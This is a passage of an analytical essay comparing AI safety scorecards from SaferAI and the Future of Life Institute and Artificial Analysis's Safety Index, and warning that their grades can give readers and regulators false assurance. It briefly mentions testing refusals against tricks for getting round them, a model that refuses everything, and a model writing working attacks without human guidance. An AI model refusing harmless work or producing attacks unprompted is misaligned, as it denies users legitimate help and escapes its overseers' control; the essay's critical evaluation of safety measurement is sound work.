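| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 |

SaferAI and the Institute rank the companies in the same order, except for Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI says this is because it marks written commitments, whereas the Institute also considers what companies do. Meta's policy has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on watching for new dangers after release, while Google DeepMind's has more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But the Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and a B- for information sharing, and gave Meta a D+ for both.

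This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the Institute's domains, safety frameworks, also covers published policies. It uses SaferAI's four groups as its indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, yet the Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They may have read newer versions of the policies, since their evidence runs to June 2026, or they may have judged similar text differently. A single judgement could also close SaferAI's small gap between the two companies. Lowering Meta's mark for publishing its risk models by one step, from 50 to 25 per cent, would take a full point off its total.

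The shared evidence also means the two scorecards are not fully independent, so their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI come first is a little less convincing than it looks.

The difference between promises and conduct is clearer for xAI, which SaferAI scored at 16 per cent, close to the median. SaferAI takes commitments at face value, though it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised. The Institute could take conduct into account, and it gave xAI an F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children. Franklin's grid of 21 instruments and 29 risks has the same limitation as SaferAI's scorecard, because it too records what documents contain.

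### A safety index that measures refusals

An index with "safety" in its title can measure something much narrower than the word suggests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced its Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index scores models rather than developers, and measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

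The index combines five sets of test requests, one of which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting round them. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come top, so the score also includes the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Refusals carry more weight because the harms include child abuse, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

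Artificial Analysis also worked with NVIDIA, Microsoft and others on a list of five broad areas of risk. The index so far covers only parts of two, cybersecurity and harmful content. Artificial Analysis has left data protection, bias and the way people interact with AI (including deception) for later versions. It says it chose harms that nearly everyone condemns, left out those where the right answer depends on judgement or context, and regards the index as a starting point.

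This is a sensible way to begin, but the index is also meant to help people choose a model. A company could pick the highest-scoring model for its customer-service assistant and still have the leak. The index does not yet test whether a model gives away personal data or uses its tools maliciously. Even if it did, a test of one model's replies couldn't show which features the company would later switch on.

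Test conditions also affect the comparison. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety filters. That is a fair test of what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can run an open-weight model without filters. But a hospital that added its own filters to an open-weight model would get a safer system than the score suggests.

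Mistral, which releases open-weight models, made a related complaint in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argued that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open models even though the businesses that use them can build in whatever controls they need. Such a penalty may explain some of Mistral's low score, but not its F for existential safety, which the reviewers gave partly because Mistral's leaders play down the most serious risks.

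### The case for publishing scores

Readers of either company scorecard don't have to rely on the total. The Institute publishes every domain grade and the evidence its reviewers saw, so a reader can quickly find Anthropic's D+ on existential safety. SaferAI publishes all 780 of its marks, with a quotation and a reason for each.

They can also argue that such low marks hardly reassure anyone. The highest score was a C+ on one scorecard and about a third of the available marks on the other. The Future of Life Institute published its index with reviewers' comments, and one reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Axios points out that several reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI. If that made them grade harshly, the index is less likely to create false assurance, though it could still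 rank the companies in the wrong order.

The strongest argument for scorecards is that comparison puts pressure on companies. Once one company has made a commitment, its rivals can't easily say that it is impractical. SaferAI found that 16 of its 65 criteria had their highest mark from a company outside the five leading developers, so even the leaders have something to copy. (It may also be easier for a company to promise strict controls when its models are too weak to need them.)

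There is little evidence that this pressure works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that its survey of companies was already affecting their internal discussions and that more than half of them now answer it. Five of the nine did so this time, but xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

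SaferAI found similar policy changes while it was still grading companies. In February 2025, xAI's draft policy promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August, the policy said only that xAI "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal councils that oversee its policy. SaferAI's fixed criteria made these changes easy to spot, and both companies lost marks, though the scorecard did not prevent the changes.

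### Who could be falsely assured

People who see only the ranking are most obviously at risk of false assurance. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) begins by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", according to independent experts. The full article is far from reassuring, since it reports the C+ a few lines later and is about Anthropic's possible link to an attack on a school in Iran. But the opening shows how "the highest grade among nine companies" can become "the safest in the world", and many readers won't get past the first line.

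Even the full grade does not show how much danger remains. Both scorecards mostly measure how well companies manage risk, and the amount of risk they have to manage differs enormously. The Institute's introduction describes an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. A company with a C+ and a model like that may be more dangerous than one with an F and a much weaker model. If a company's models became twice as capable while its practices stayed the same, its grade might not change.

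Low marks on SaferAI's scorecard guard readers against false assurance, but a company can raise its mark by adding commitments to its written policy. A company at the median could triple its score, from 18 to 54 per cent, by copying its rivals' best commitments, without changing anything it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that companies may make strong promises mainly for the sake of their reputation, and that outsiders can't tell when this is so without independent audits.

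Regulators could make a more serious mistake by treating a good score as evidence that a company's safety process works. SaferAI suggests that regulators use its assessments to judge whether policies meet legal requirements, and that future work could map its criteria onto the EU's code. This would save regulators a lot of effort, and the criteria are more specific than most laws. But SaferAI warns that it checks whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could get a good mark for setting a clear, measurable danger threshold even if the threshold were so high that any model would do harm before reaching it.

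A pass mark would make this worse. If a regulator required 50 per cent overall, a company could pass while scoring zero on both unknown risks and risk modelling, which together make up 15 per cent of the total. The public would hear that the company had met the official standard, which sounds much more reassuring than a C+ from a campaigning non-profit.

The regulator could avoid some of this by setting a minimum mark for each of the most important criteria, in addition to any overall mark. Unlike SaferAI, it would also have the power to inspect internal records, so it could check whether a company had run the tests it promised and which features were switched off during them.
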